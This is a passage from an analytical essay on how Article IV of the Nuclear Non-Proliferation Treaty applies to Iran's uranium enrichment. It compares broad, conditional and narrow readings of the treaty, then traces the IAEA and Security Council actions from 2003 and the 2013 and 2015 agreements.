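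Iran had committed safeguards breaches dating back to the mid-1980s, and Perkovich concludes that it had therefore "lost, at least temporarily, full enjoyment of its original nuclear rights". He calls this an enforcement problem, not a rights problem, and uses the distinction to answer the charge of discrimination. Nobody was asking parties in good standing to limit their programmes. The Council had asked Iran to suspend enrichment, after which negotiators would discuss the conditions under which it might resume.

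Goodman reaches a similar position by different reasoning. He derives the permission to enrich from the treaty's prohibitions, so his argument depends little on the right itself. He calls disputes about the scope of the right "both bitter and pointless", because asserting a right has no practical effect and the parties can agree only on text that repeats the treaty.

In May 2026, the European Union affirmed the inalienable right in Article IV's own words, including the condition that it be exercised in conformity with Articles I and II. Iran's working paper describes the right as one to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and omits the condition.

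### The narrow reading

Sokolski and Squassoni make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the treaty never mentions a right to make nuclear fuel. Perkovich and Goodman agree, and this claim leaves open whether fuel-making is allowed. The second is that inspectors cannot detect a diversion from an enrichment or reprocessing plant early enough to stop a bomb, so governments should not treat such plants as peaceful. Only the second claim separates Sokolski and Squassoni from the conditional reading. They oppose Iranian enrichment whatever the quantity, location or inspection arrangements.

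Christopher Ford had contested Iran's claims as an official in the first George W. Bush administration. In 2009 he argued on the website New Paradigms Forum that Article IV protects the research, production and use of "nuclear energy" itself and gives no state a right to any particular technology. He thought governments should judge each technology by its proliferation risk. He warned that Article IV would become "the NPT's suicide note" if they accepted Iran's claim, because every country would then have a legal right to go to the edge of a weapon.

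The prepared US speech to the review conference on 29 April 2026 fits the conditional reading, because it concerns Iran's conduct. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Christopher Yeaw (2026), an assistant secretary in the US State Department, accused Iran of a "flagrant violation of Article III", cited two findings of non-compliance in 20 years, and said that Iran's most highly enriched uranium had no credible civilian justification. He made no general claim in the speech about a right to enrich. Sokolski writes that Yeaw told the conference that day that Iran's inalienable right to enrich was "imaginary", which would give the narrow reading official backing, but the prepared speech does not contain the word.

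Yeaw may have made the remark outside the prepared speech. According to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a civil-society bulletin, the US delegation also used its rights of reply that week to defend its conduct towards Iran. If the remark was a retort in debate, it would be weak evidence that Washington has adopted the narrow reading.

### What the treaty's silence means

The broad and narrow readings both rely on the fact that Article IV does not mention enrichment. Sokolski and Squassoni, who defend the narrow reading, infer that there is no right to enrich, while Joyner and the Russian delegation infer that there is no restriction on enrichment.

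The argument that the right excludes enrichment because Article IV does not mention it would also exclude reactors, uranium mining and cancer therapy, since the article names no technology. Ford avoids this problem by denying that the article creates a right to any technology. His position is more consistent, but it leaves the right with little definite content, because a government could satisfy it by selling another country electricity.

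Joyner's argument from silence is stronger on whether a state may enrich uranium. One of his readers asked what right countries outside the NPT have to enrich if enrichment is not a sovereign freedom. A defender of the narrow reading has to say that parties to the treaty gave up this freedom when they accepted the ban on manufacturing weapons, which does not mention enrichment.

But the *Lotus* principle establishes only a freedom. A shopkeeper's freedom to open on Sundays doesn't oblige anyone to supply him or buy from him. If enrichment is lawful only because no rule prohibits it, another state's refusal to sell centrifuges is lawful for the same reason, since no rule clearly requires the sale. Joyner sees that he needs a further argument, so he turns to fundamental rights. Russia and Iran often skip this step and infer from the absence of a restriction in the treaty that restrictions imposed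 by others are illegitimate.

### Does "inalienable" add anything?

Supporters of the broad reading rely heavily on this word. In its paper, Iran cites the opening of Article IV, under which nothing in the treaty affects the right, and infers that measures against proliferation must not hamper the right. After another clash at the UN in October 2026, Press TV stated the Iranian position in a headline, *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026).

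The word "inalienable" counts against anyone who treats peaceful nuclear energy as a privilege that suppliers may grant or cancel, but it doesn't show what the right includes. Joyner's argument has a gap here. He starts from the parties' recognition of an inalienable right, but he says openly that including enrichment in that right is his own interpretation. The 190 or so parties recognised the words of Article IV, and some of them have always disputed that interpretation. Their signatures are therefore good evidence of a widely accepted right to peaceful nuclear energy but poor evidence of a fundamental right to enrich.

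The claim that the right is *jus cogens* is even harder to sustain. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a rule has that status only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that it allows no departure. Standard examples are the bans on genocide and slavery. Long-standing disagreement about whether the right to enrich exists makes such acceptance difficult to find.

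In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised not to enrich uranium. If "inalienable" meant that a state could not bind itself in this way, the promise would be invalid, but neither government has treated it as invalid. A defender of the broad reading can reasonably reply that the UAE kept the right and agreed not to use it. The agreement gives this reply some support, since Sokolski notes that the UAE may renegotiate if the United States offers a neighbour better terms. But the reply also makes "inalienable" less useful in a negotiation, because a state could then accept a complete ban on enrichment without giving up the right.

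### Energy, or the technology behind it?

Ford's reading depends on taking "nuclear energy" to mean a benefit that countries can enjoy without owning every machine that helps produce it. President Obama used similar language in his April 2009 Prague speech, when he spoke of countries' right to "access peaceful power" without increasing the risks of proliferation. Many countries already get nuclear power without owning all the machinery, and Iran's own power reactor runs on Russian fuel.

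The article would make little sense if "energy" meant only electricity, because the right is to "develop research, production and use", and a country that just buys power develops neither research nor production. The term also has a wider meaning in nuclear diplomacy. The IAEA's statute, which Iran quotes, refers to research on atomic energy and its "development and practical application". Goodman counts radiation therapy and food preservation among peaceful uses, and notes that they are found nearly everywhere, while 31 countries operate nuclear power plants.

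Ford's argument does not depend on the electricity-only meaning, though. He can accept that the right covers research and medicine and still say that it protects those purposes but not every means of achieving them. On that view, a supplier who offers reliable fuel to a state that wanted centrifuges has respected its right. The weakness is that Article IV gives the right to develop nuclear energy to "all the Parties", while Ford would in effect let the governments worried about proliferation decide when bought fuel is an adequate substitute. A state that fears losing its supply in a political quarrel will not trust those governments to judge its needs.

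Article III's clause on exporting enrichment equipment is also a problem for his reading, because it suggests that the drafters saw enrichment as a possible means of peaceful nuclear development.

### "In conformity with Articles I and II"

No serious commentator argues that Article IV lets a state build bombs. The disagreement is about how the duty not to build them relates to the right to peaceful use. Joyner says that the right is not "contingent" and treats Articles II and III as separate obligations. On this reading, a state that breaches one of them must remedy the breach but keeps its right. Perkovich treats conformity with such obligations as a condition of the right, so the right itself weakens when a state does not conform.

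The wording supports Perkovich's reading. The phrase about conformity is in the same sentence as the right and describes how parties are to exercise it. If the drafters had wanted only a separate obligation, they could have left the phrase out, because Articles I and II bind the parties anyway. Joyner could answer that treaties often repeat duties for emphasis, but interpreters usually prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect.

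Whether Iran's record met the condition is much less clear. In the discussion below Joyner's post, one reader pointed out that nobody had formally found Iran in breach of Article I or II. The finding against Iran concerned its safeguards agreement, which falls under Article III, and the condition does not mention that article. Another reader replied that Article IV also requires a programme to be "for peaceful purposes", so a secret plant might fail that test even if it conformed to Articles I and II. According to Goodman, the United States did conclude that Iran's undeclared programme was meant to produce weapons, in violation of Article II, but that is the judgment of one government, which is Iran's adversary.

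Perkovich's argument from Article III to Article II rests on evidence. Iran had breached its safeguards agreement and had not answered the questions that followed, so the IAEA could not confirm that the programme was peaceful. His argument does not require proof that Iran was building a bomb. Iran's defenders preferred to quote the IAEA's November 2003 report, which said the agency had found "no evidence" linking the undeclared work to weapons. Perkovich compares it with the August 2006 report, in which the agency said it "remains unable to verify" the programme's peaceful nature. Both statements can be true, and the dispute is over which should decide what Iran may do.

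A serious objection to this approach is that it shifts the burden of proof to the state. Any country would find it difficult to prove that it is doing no secret work. A rule that suspended rights wherever inspectors could not rule out secret work would affect many states that nobody suspects, especially those without additional protocols. Perkovich reduces this problem by starting from an established breach. His argument is persuasive with that limit, but the limit is his own addition to Article IV.

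### Whether inspectors can give enough warning

The best argument for the narrow reading is one Sokolski and Squassoni take from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, in which leading experts from the American bomb programme advised their government on international control of atomic energy. The experts concluded that enrichment and plutonium recycling were too close to bomb-making for inspection to safeguard them reliably. Sokolski and Squassoni summarise this as inspection being "less than useless", because it would draw attention to the danger while letting the activity go on. They estimate that any country making nuclear fuel could produce bombs within weeks or months.

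The arithmetic supports them, at least for large plants. Enriching enough uranium from 3.67% to 90% for one significant quantity takes about 1,900 SWU, assuming tails of 0.3% uranium-235. A plant big enough to fuel one large power reactor could do that work in roughly five days. Rearranging the cascades would take additional time, and the weapon would still have to be built, but an inspector who came once a month might find the material already gone. Cameras and continuous monitors would reveal the loss sooner, but a government can switch them off. Sokolski stresses that a state can expel foreign inspectors or operators at any time, citing Iran's expulsion of Western nuclear personnel in 1979.

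Iran usually answers that no nuclear material has gone missing. Najafi told the 2026 conference that the IAEA had accounted for Iran's enriched uranium "up to its last gram" and had never reported a diversion. Yeaw complained the same day that Iran had refused the agency critical access to the material, and information about it, for nearly a year. Even a clean record shows only that a state has not diverted material so far. Sokolski and Squassoni worry about how much warning there would be if it did.

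A stronger reply is that an activity can be dangerous and still legal. "Peaceful" in Article IV describes a purpose, and a state's ability to change that purpose quickly is not evidence that it has done so. The NPT's drafters knew that enriched uranium could be used in bombs, and they wrote safeguards for its production into Article III. They may have trusted inspection too much, but a mistaken assumption does not change the terms the parties agreed to, and an interpreter who corrects the mistake is amending the treaty. Sokolski and Squassoni could answer that treaty terms take their meaning partly from the treaty's object and purpose, and that the purpose of this one is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. That argument supports caution in doubtful cases, but it is a weak basis for ruling out a technology that another article expressly provides for.

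The narrow reading also has a consistency problem. Sokolski himself says that the Acheson–Lilienthal experts wanted no nation to make nuclear fuel, but the narrow reading applies their argument only to states without nuclear weapons, and several of those already enrich or reprocess. Sokolski and Squassoni name Japan, the states of Euratom (the European nuclear community), Argentina and Brazil, and describe American acceptance of their plants as a series of "hall-passes". They admit the inconsistency but say there is no reason to repeat such mistakes.

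In June 2026 Sokolski proposed that NPT members stop helping any *additional* non-weapon state to enrich or reprocess. This is coherent as a policy for suppliers, and it doesn't require the narrow reading, since on Goodman's account no supplier has to share the technology. It would be much harder to defend as a rule about who may enrich, because permanently allowing Germany to enrich but not Saudi Arabia is difficult to reconcile with the words "without discrimination".

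### Forfeiture, and who would declare it

The forfeiture argument holds that a state can lose the right through its own misconduct. It is intuitively appealing because, if a safeguards breach had no effect on the right, a government caught with a secret plant could still demand that suppliers help it build another. Iran's working paper comes close to this result. It would have suppliers end restrictions on any state whose comprehensive safeguards agreement is "in force", and an agreement stays in force even while a state is violating it.

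Iran's wording leaves room for a less extreme position. It objects to limits based on "allegations", but does not say what should follow when the IAEA's Board of Governors has confirmed an allegation. Its UN mission has also accepted IAEA supervision as a condition. *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the mission said the law sets no limit on enrichment levels "so long as it is conducted under the IAEA's" supervision. In June 2025, Iran's parliament had required the government to suspend all co-operation with the agency until the country's nuclear facilities were secure. Iran blames that year's strikes for the interruption, but under the mission's condition, enrichment without supervision would lack legal protection.

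The main difficulty for Perkovich is that the NPT gives no one the task of declaring a forfeiture. Several bodies have a part of it:

- The IAEA's Board of Governors can make a finding of non-compliance, but it does not rule on Article II or Article IV.
- The IAEA can suspend the rights and privileges of membership, as Goodman notes it has done in cases of non-compliance. This affects a state's help from the agency and leaves its freedom to enrich alone.
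- The Security Council can order a state to stop. Perkovich describes it as the generally understood enforcer of the treaty, and cites a 1992 statement in which its president called proliferation a threat to international peace and security.
- Individual governments can reach their own conclusions and act on them in trade and diplomacy, but their conclusions do not bind anyone else.

General treaty law does little to fill the gap. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party seriously breaches a multilateral treaty, the others can suspend all or part of it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach has a more limited power to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Neither kind of suspension is automatic, and the NPT's other parties are very unlikely to agree unanimously, given Russia's position.

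If Article IV's savings clause preserves a right that states already had, as Goodman maintains, "forfeiture" is a loose description. A state that breaks the treaty can lose the treaty's protection but cannot easily lose a right that came from elsewhere. It can no longer cite Article IV against those who restrict it, and the restrictions need another basis, such as a Council order or a supplier's freedom not to sell. This version claims less than Perkovich's and is easier to defend. It also explains how Perkovich can call the loss temporary, since the Council can withdraw an order and suppliers can resume trade without anyone having to restore a right.

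It does not say when they should. Perkovich expected enrichment to become negotiable once Iran had restored confidence in its intentions, but other governments decide whether it has, and the one most hostile to Iran may be the last to agree. Iran could answer the inspectors' questions and still not know whether it had done enough. That uncertainty gives some support to Iran's complaint that the condition is political.

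### Divided camps

American officials have not kept to one reading. Ford recounts that he and others publicly contested Iran's claim during Bush's first term, but that an Energy Department publication then endorsed Iran's interpretation. By his account, a State Department clarification to Congress in late 2007 added to the confusion. He found Obama's early speeches ambiguous because Obama used the language of rights when discussing nuclear power but did not mention making fuel. In July 2009 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, told Iran that it did not have the right to "the full enrichment and reprocessing cycle under your control". Ford thought this evasive because the Security Council's orders made her statement true whatever Article IV meant.

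Sokolski, introducing the article he wrote with Squassoni, says that senior officials under both Bush and Obama publicly conceded the right, and calls the concession "dead wrong". Ford's reading of Obama's speeches dates from 2009, several years before the nuclear deal with Iran, so both accounts can be correct. Officials may also mean different things by the concession. An official who tells Iran that it may enrich in principle accepts that enrichment is permitted, but does not promise equipment or immunity from sanctions.

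The demand has changed under President Trump. His Middle East envoy Morgan Ortagus told the Security Council that there could be "no enrichment inside Iran", according to Ynet's *US, Iran clash at UN over nuclear talks and enrichment demands*. She presented this as an expectation for an agreement. A government can ask for that without taking a view on Article IV, just as it can ask a country to give up missiles that no treaty bans. According to Sokolski, Trump said on 12 May 2026 that Iran could enrich after a moratorium.

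America's allies have their own reasons to be cautious about the narrow reading. Germany and the Netherlands have enrichment industries, which it would put outside Article IV's protection. The conditional reading suits them better because it lets them defend their own plants and still object to Iran's. Reaching Critical Will reports that at the 2026 conference France, Germany, Britain and Australia backed the US objection to Iran's election as a vice-president, citing Iran's conduct. Turkey, a NATO member, rejected an American request to renounce fuel-making altogether.

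The non-aligned states are not uniform either. The UAE belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose position Iran cites, but it has renounced enrichment by treaty and joined the objection to Iran's vice-presidency. Its renunciation is consistent with the broad reading, which leaves the choice to each state, but it shows that a member can reject a national fuel cycle as policy while the movement defends the right to one. Goodman believes that most states accept that the suppliers' export guidelines reinforce the treaty's aims, although some complain that the guidelines impede co-operation. China, the other large power that often sides with Iran, used wording that any of the three camps could accept when it told the conference that peaceful use is an inalienable right of the parties (Shen, 2026, *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People’s Republic of China*).

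The table gives each reading's answers as its main defenders have stated them. Joyner goes further than most on sanctions, and Ford is less absolute than Sokolski and Squassoni about which technologies a state may have.

| Question | Broad reading | Conditional reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a non-nuclear-weapon state enrich? | Yes, at any level, if the work is peaceful and under safeguards | Yes, while it keeps its non-proliferation and safeguards duties, but the treaty does not guarantee it | Not as of right, because fuel-making is too close to bomb-making |
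| Must other states help? | Yes, and suppliers must lift their restrictions on safeguarded states | They must co-operate in peaceful uses, but need not supply enrichment technology | No, and they should refuse to help new enrichers |
| May others penalise or prevent it? | No. Sanctions and attacks violate the right, and for Joyner so does a Security Council order to stop | Suppliers may set conditions at any time, and the Security Council may act after a breach | Yes, they may press a state to stop even if it has accepted inspection |
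| Can a state lose the freedom through misconduct? | Not because of allegations, and Iran's paper does not say what a proven breach would change | Yes, at least temporarily, though the NPT names no body to declare or end the loss | There is no right to lose |

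## Iran, 2003 to 2015: an order to stop, then a deal that left the right undefined

In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had processed nuclear material for years without declaring it, and the dispute over how to read Article IV now involved a real case. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. In 2015 six powers agreed with Iran on how much it would enrich. Neither settled whether Article IV covers enrichment, and the deal's negotiators deliberately left that question open.

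### A voluntary pause, then a finding

The IAEA's report of 10 November 2003 detailed Iran's failures to report nuclear material and how it was used, and to declare the facilities involved. That month, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing while it negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to Reed's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006), Iran broke the terms intermittently until November 2004, when it made a more specific agreement with the three governments. On 10 August 2005, Iran removed the IAEA's seals from its plant at Esfahan, which converts uranium into the gas used in centrifuges.

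Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the UN, blamed the Europeans. He said they had asked Iran that August for "a binding commitment not to pursue fuel cycle activities". Iran had offered to pause these activities during negotiations and now faced a demand to give up the technology.

The Board of Governors responded on 24 September 2005 with a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), which found that Iran's breaches amounted to non-compliance under the agency's statute. The agency had already reported these breaches in November 2003, and the Board acknowledged "good progress" in correcting them. Iran could therefore argue that the timing was political, because what had changed since 2003 was its decision to end a pause that the Board itself called "a voluntary, non legally binding confidence building measure".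 But the delay did not undo the breaches, and after two and a half years of inspections Iran had still not answered some of the agency's important questions.

The Board also said that Iran's history of concealment and the "resulting absence of confidence" in its programme raised questions for the Security Council, a reason that did not depend on the breaches alone. In the preamble, the Board recalled Article IV, including the condition about Articles I and II, but did not explain how it applied. The Board then "urged" Iran to restore the suspension. It could not require this, as Reed concedes, because neither the NPT nor the agency's statute lets the IAEA order a state to suspend fuel-cycle work.

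Twenty-two members voted for the finding, only Venezuela voted against it, and twelve abstained, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. India, Ghana and Singapore, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, voted for it. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) said the split showed "the absence of international consensus". The finding did not need consensus to be valid, but Iran could reasonably conclude that its opponents were not united.

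### Six resolutions

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. In June, the five permanent members and Germany offered Iran a package. According to the text published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, they promised to "reaffirm Iran's inalienable right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and to help build new reactors. Britain's ambassador later said the benefits also included a share in an enrichment plant in Russia and legally binding assurances of fuel supply. The six countries were offering nuclear energy without the equipment for making fuel, which is close to how Christopher Ford later interpreted the right.

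Iran said it would answer by 22 August, but the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1696 on 31 July, by 14 votes to 1, according to the record of its *5500th meeting* (2006). Qatar voted against, saying it saw no harm in waiting a few more days while the region was in flames. The Council let Iran speak only after the vote.

The UN Security Council recalled in the preamble to its resolution "the right of States Party, in conformity with Articles I and II" to develop peaceful nuclear energy. In the operative part, it demanded that Iran "suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development". The Council did not try to reconcile the two passages. Argentina's delegate said he had voted in favour bearing in mind that the text reaffirmed the right.

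Iran did not suspend enrichment, and five more resolutions followed. In December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which blocked trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and froze the assets of people and organisations supporting the programme (UN, 2006). Resolutions 1747 in 2007 and 1803 in 2008 imposed further sanctions, while resolution 1835, also in 2008, repeated the demands without adding sanctions. The last, resolution 1929 in June 2010, expanded an arms embargo and tightened restrictions on banks and shipping companies.

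By then the Council was divided. Brazil and Turkey voted against resolution 1929 and Lebanon abstained, according to UN (2010). Three weeks earlier, Brazil, Turkey and Iran had negotiated the Tehran declaration, which proposed exchanging Iranian enriched uranium for reactor fuel. It expressly included enrichment in the right to nuclear energy, which the Council had never done. Brazil told the Council that this approach would have ensured the "full exercise" of Iran's right while providing verifiable assurances that its nuclear programme was peaceful.

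Zarif had set out Iran's objections at the 2006 meeting. "Iran's right to enrich uranium is recognized under the NPT," he said, and he called the Council's action a violation of international law. He pointed out that the IAEA had not yet been able to rule out undeclared activities in 45 other countries, 14 of them European. That is a good answer to anyone who treats the IAEA's inability to rule out such activities as proof of guilt, but a weaker one to the Board, which had also found a long record of concealment in Iran.

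He also complained that what was forbidden kept changing. He noted that as late as January 2003, the US State Department had urged Russia to stop helping Iran build its power reactor at Bushehr. By 2006 the six powers were offering to help with reactors and objecting to enrichment. The change favoured Iran, but it supports his point that governments decided what to forbid according to their policies at the time, since Article IV had not changed.

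### Does the Charter override the right?

Reed argues that resolution 1696 supersedes whatever the NPT offers, so Iran's reading of Article IV no longer matters. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other agreement. China, which was much less hostile to Iran than the United States was, also cited Article 25 when it urged Iran to comply.

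Joyner replies in Arms Control Law that Article 103 concerns conflicts between obligations. Article IV gives Iran a right, he argues, so there is no competing obligation for the Charter to override. He adds that Article 103 addresses member states and does not cover the Council's own duties, which on his theory include respecting the fundamental rights of states.

Joyner is correct about the wording, but the point helps Iran less than it appears to. If Iran's right is a freedom to enrich, a new obligation can restrict it without any rule about which obligation prevails. Someone who is free to travel but signs a contract to stay at home for a month has to stay at home. Iran agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions when it joined the UN, so Article 25 of the Charter may be enough on its own. Article 103 matters more to suppliers. For example, Article IV of the Non-Proliferation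 Treaty obliges Russia to facilitate nuclear exchange with Iran, while resolution 1737 forbade it to deliver certain equipment. Those obligations can conflict, and under Article 103 the Charter obligation prevails.

The closest precedent is probably the Lockerbie case, which one of Joyner's readers asked about. In 1992, Libya argued before the International Court of Justice that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two men suspected of bombing an airliner. The Security Council had meanwhile ordered Libya to meet American and British demands to hand them over. The Court declined to protect the rights Libya claimed, because Libya's obligation to carry out the Council's decision appeared to prevail over the treaty. This weakens Joyner's argument, since the Court did not treat the word "right" as an obstacle. But the ruling was preliminary, and the parties ended the case before the Court ruled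 on the merits.

Joyner's argument against the order therefore has to rely on his claim that the right is *jus cogens*, which is hard to defend while the parties disagree about whether the right includes enrichment.

A more promising objection concerns the Council's powers. Binding measures under Chapter VII of the Charter depend on Article 39, under which the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. Zarif said that Iran's programme was no such threat and that the Council's involvement was "void of any legal basis". Reed answers that the decision belongs to the Council, which made it by adopting resolution 1696. The text is less clear than she suggests, because the Council said in it that it was concerned by "proliferation risks" but not that it had determined a threat to the peace. The US ambassador, John Bolton, called Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons a direct threat to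 peace and security, but he spoke for only one member. One can reasonably infer a determination from the Council's use of Chapter VII, though it would have been better to state it on such a contested question.

Coffey (2016), in *Let's Get Into the Legalities*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, takes the objection further, arguing that both the IAEA and the Council exceeded their powers many times. She sees the crisis as a legal dispute that governments handled as a political one, and she argues that they prolonged it by avoiding Iran's legal claims. She criticizes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, for saying that "we should not really tinker around about legalities".

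Her complaint about neglect has some force, given that the Council voted before hearing Iran, but it is harder to show that the order was unlawful. The Charter protects matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an explicit exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII and gives the Council wide discretion over what counts as a threat. The order was probably valid, which would mean that Iran broke the Charter by continuing to enrich, regardless of what Article IV means. Reed herself says the resolution prevails "whatever the merits" of Iran's earlier arguments.

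### Suspending a right without denying it

The Council adopted resolution 1696 under Article 40 of the Charter, which allows provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse. Under that article, such measures are "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned". The Council could therefore order Iran to stop its centrifuges without deciding whether Iran had a right to run them, just as a judge can freeze a disputed bank account without deciding who owns the money.

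Several governments described the order in these terms. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said suspension was "not a goal in itself" and called it an interim measure. Britain said the six powers' proposals included a procedure for reviewing the moratorium once confidence in Iran had returned. Tanzania voted in favour and said the resolution was not meant to constrain Iran's right to civilian nuclear energy. In 2010 the US ambassador, Susan Rice, said the sanctions in resolution 1929 were not aimed at that right, according to Iran Watch's *Statements by National Governments* (2010).

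Denying the right would have required the Council to state that Iran was not entitled to enrich uranium, or had lost the entitlement. Governments with incompatible readings of Article IV could not easily have voted for that, but they could vote for a suspension. Supporters of the broad reading could accept it as a temporary limit on a real right. Supporters of the conditional reading could see it as a consequence of Iran's breaches, and supporters of the narrow reading could see it as a halt to enrichment that Iran should never have started.

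But the distinction weakens over time. Resolution 1696 set no end date for the suspension. From December 2006 the Council acted under Article 41, which covers sanctions and lacks Article 40's protection for the parties' claims. The Council promised to end the sanctions once Iran had fully complied, but the Council itself had to decide whether Iran had done so, and any permanent member could have vetoed that decision. A state in this position has good reason to suspect that a temporary measure will become permanent.

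Emily Landau rejected the idea of a temporary confidence-building measure altogether. In INSS's *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, a 2012 paper from an Israeli research institute, she accepted that the right to nuclear energy includes enrichment but argued that a state loses it by working on weapons. Governments therefore needed criteria for identifying such work before a bomb existed. She proposed four kinds of evidence:

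- attempts to conceal nuclear activities
- details that the IAEA considers highly suspicious
- refusal to co-operate with inspectors
- inferences from technical choices, such as Iran's construction of a plant at Fordow with room for only about 3,000 centrifuges

Published criteria would help a suspended state as well as its critics, because the state would know which suspicions it had to remove. But Landau's own use of the criteria shows how hard removing them could be. She cited a US intelligence estimate that Iran had run a weapons programme until at least 2003, then said there was no reasonable basis for believing Iran had scrapped it. Iran would have had to prove that it no longer had a weapons programme, and she did not say what proof would be enough.

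### November 2013: two sentences side by side

By late 2013 Iran was enriching on a much larger scale than when the Security Council first ordered it to stop. Its talks with the six powers in Geneva stalled on 10 November. In *Stalled Iran Nuclear Talks Highlight Divergent Interpretation*, a post for a Harvard law journal, Belyea (2013) attributed the stall to Iran's insistence on a right to enrich. The United States replied that it did not believe in an "inherent right to enrichment".

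Belyea identified three arguments the United States could make: that the UN Charter limited Iran's right under the NPT, that Article IV does not mention enrichment, or that Iran had broken Article II and could no longer claim the right. The second implies that the right does not cover enrichment, while the other two could justify stopping Iran even if it does. Belyea also suggested that the permanent members' unanimity in the talks might count as UN action under Article 103. That seems doubtful, because the five governments were not acting as the Security Council in those talks, and the existing resolutions were a much better basis for the American case.

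Two weeks later, on 24 November, the negotiators agreed an interim deal called the Joint Plan of Action. The right had been one obstacle, and another was the powers' concern about a reactor at Arak that could produce plutonium. To get past the disagreement over the right, the negotiators wrote in one sentence that a final settlement would let Iran enjoy "its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT, and in the next that the settlement would involve "a mutually defined enrichment programme" with practical limits. They did not connect the two sentences, so the text leaves open whether the programme would be an exercise of the right.

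In the meantime Iran agreed not to enrich above 5% for six months. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said within hours that the agreement did not recognise a right to enrich. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told Iranians that the powers had accepted that right. Kerry could cite the text to argue that a programme requiring other governments' agreement is not a right, while Rouhani could cite it to argue that the governments that had ordered Iran to stop enriching now expected it to continue.

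### What Iran agreed to in 2015

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the 2015 Iran deal, followed on 14 July 2015. Iran concluded it with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. Zarif, by now foreign minister, led the Iranian side. The full text is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which the Council adopted unanimously six days later. Its main limits on fuel-making were:

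| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | Under 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | No more than 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Location | Enrichment only at Natanz, and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years |
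| Research using uranium | Only four named types of advanced centrifuge, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Reprocessing | None, except to produce medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years |

Some of the monitoring would last longer. The IAEA would watch centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25.

The limits on material and machines reinforced each other. The 300 kg in the table is the weight of the gas, which contains only about 203 kg of uranium. That is a little over a quarter of the 740 kg of 3.67% uranium needed for one significant quantity of weapons-grade material. Iran would have had to enrich the rest from natural uranium, and all the enrichment together would have taken about 4,400 SWU. At about 0.9 SWU a year each, a common estimate, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would have needed roughly a year. American officials said this was the warning time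 they wanted.

The centrifuge limit made a large difference. The US ambassador, Samantha Power, said the deal would cut the number of centrifuges by two thirds (UN Security Council, 2015). Iran was to keep 5,060 at Natanz and another 1,044 at Fordow, where they would not enrich uranium. Together, these figures imply a previous total of about 18,000. With that many machines and the same small stockpile, the job would have taken about three months.

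In return, Iran would get sanctions relief, and under the deal's preface the limits would give way to a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial programme that included enrichment. Resolution 2231 also provided for the earlier resolutions, including the order to suspend, to end once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The Council did not say whether Iran had ever been entitled to ignore that order.

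### One text, two descriptions

The negotiators wrote phrases that each government could use at home. The deal's preface described the limits as "mutually determined", while the section on nuclear measures called them "voluntary" and referred to Iran's "own long-term plan" for enrichment. Iran could present the limits as its own choices. The other governments could reply that Iran had needed their agreement and that inspectors would check whether it complied.

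The deal's main sentence on the right was equally flexible. If the parties carried out the deal successfully, Iran would "fully enjoy" its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT's "relevant articles", in line with its obligations. On the broad reading, other governments had been obstructing a right that Iran already had. On the conditional reading, Iran had to restore confidence before it could enjoy the right fully. The plural "articles" leaves room for Article III, which the condition in Article IV doesn't mention. The sentence ended with a promise to treat Iran's programme "in the same manner" as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. For Iran this confirmed equal treatment. But the promise also depended on carrying out the deal successfully, so Iran would remain a special case for many years.

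The preamble of resolution 2231 recalled "the right of States Party" to nuclear energy, as resolution 1696 had. It also left out the word "inalienable", which the IAEA Board had used in 2005 and the six powers had used in their 2006 offer. On the day the Council voted, Iran restored the word in its own *Iran Statement Following UNSC Resolution 2231 Endorsing JCPOA* (2015), which insisted on parties' "inalienable rights" and promised that Iran would continue enriching "consistent with its own plan as agreed in the JCPOA". The statement called the earlier sanctions "baseless, unjust and unlawful", and said that nothing in the deal accepted their validity or waived any right. But it also quoted the condition about Articles I and II, which Iran's 2024 working paper would omit.

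Power told the Council that day that the deal would "cut off all pathways to fissile material" for an Iranian nuclear weapon. She was describing the effect of the limits, while Iran was describing the programme that would continue under them, and both descriptions were accurate as far as they went. The two governments disagreed about why Iran could enrich at all. Iran said that it had a right to enrich and had accepted limits for a while, whereas American officials could treat the programme as permitted only by the parties' agreement.

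### The no-precedent clause

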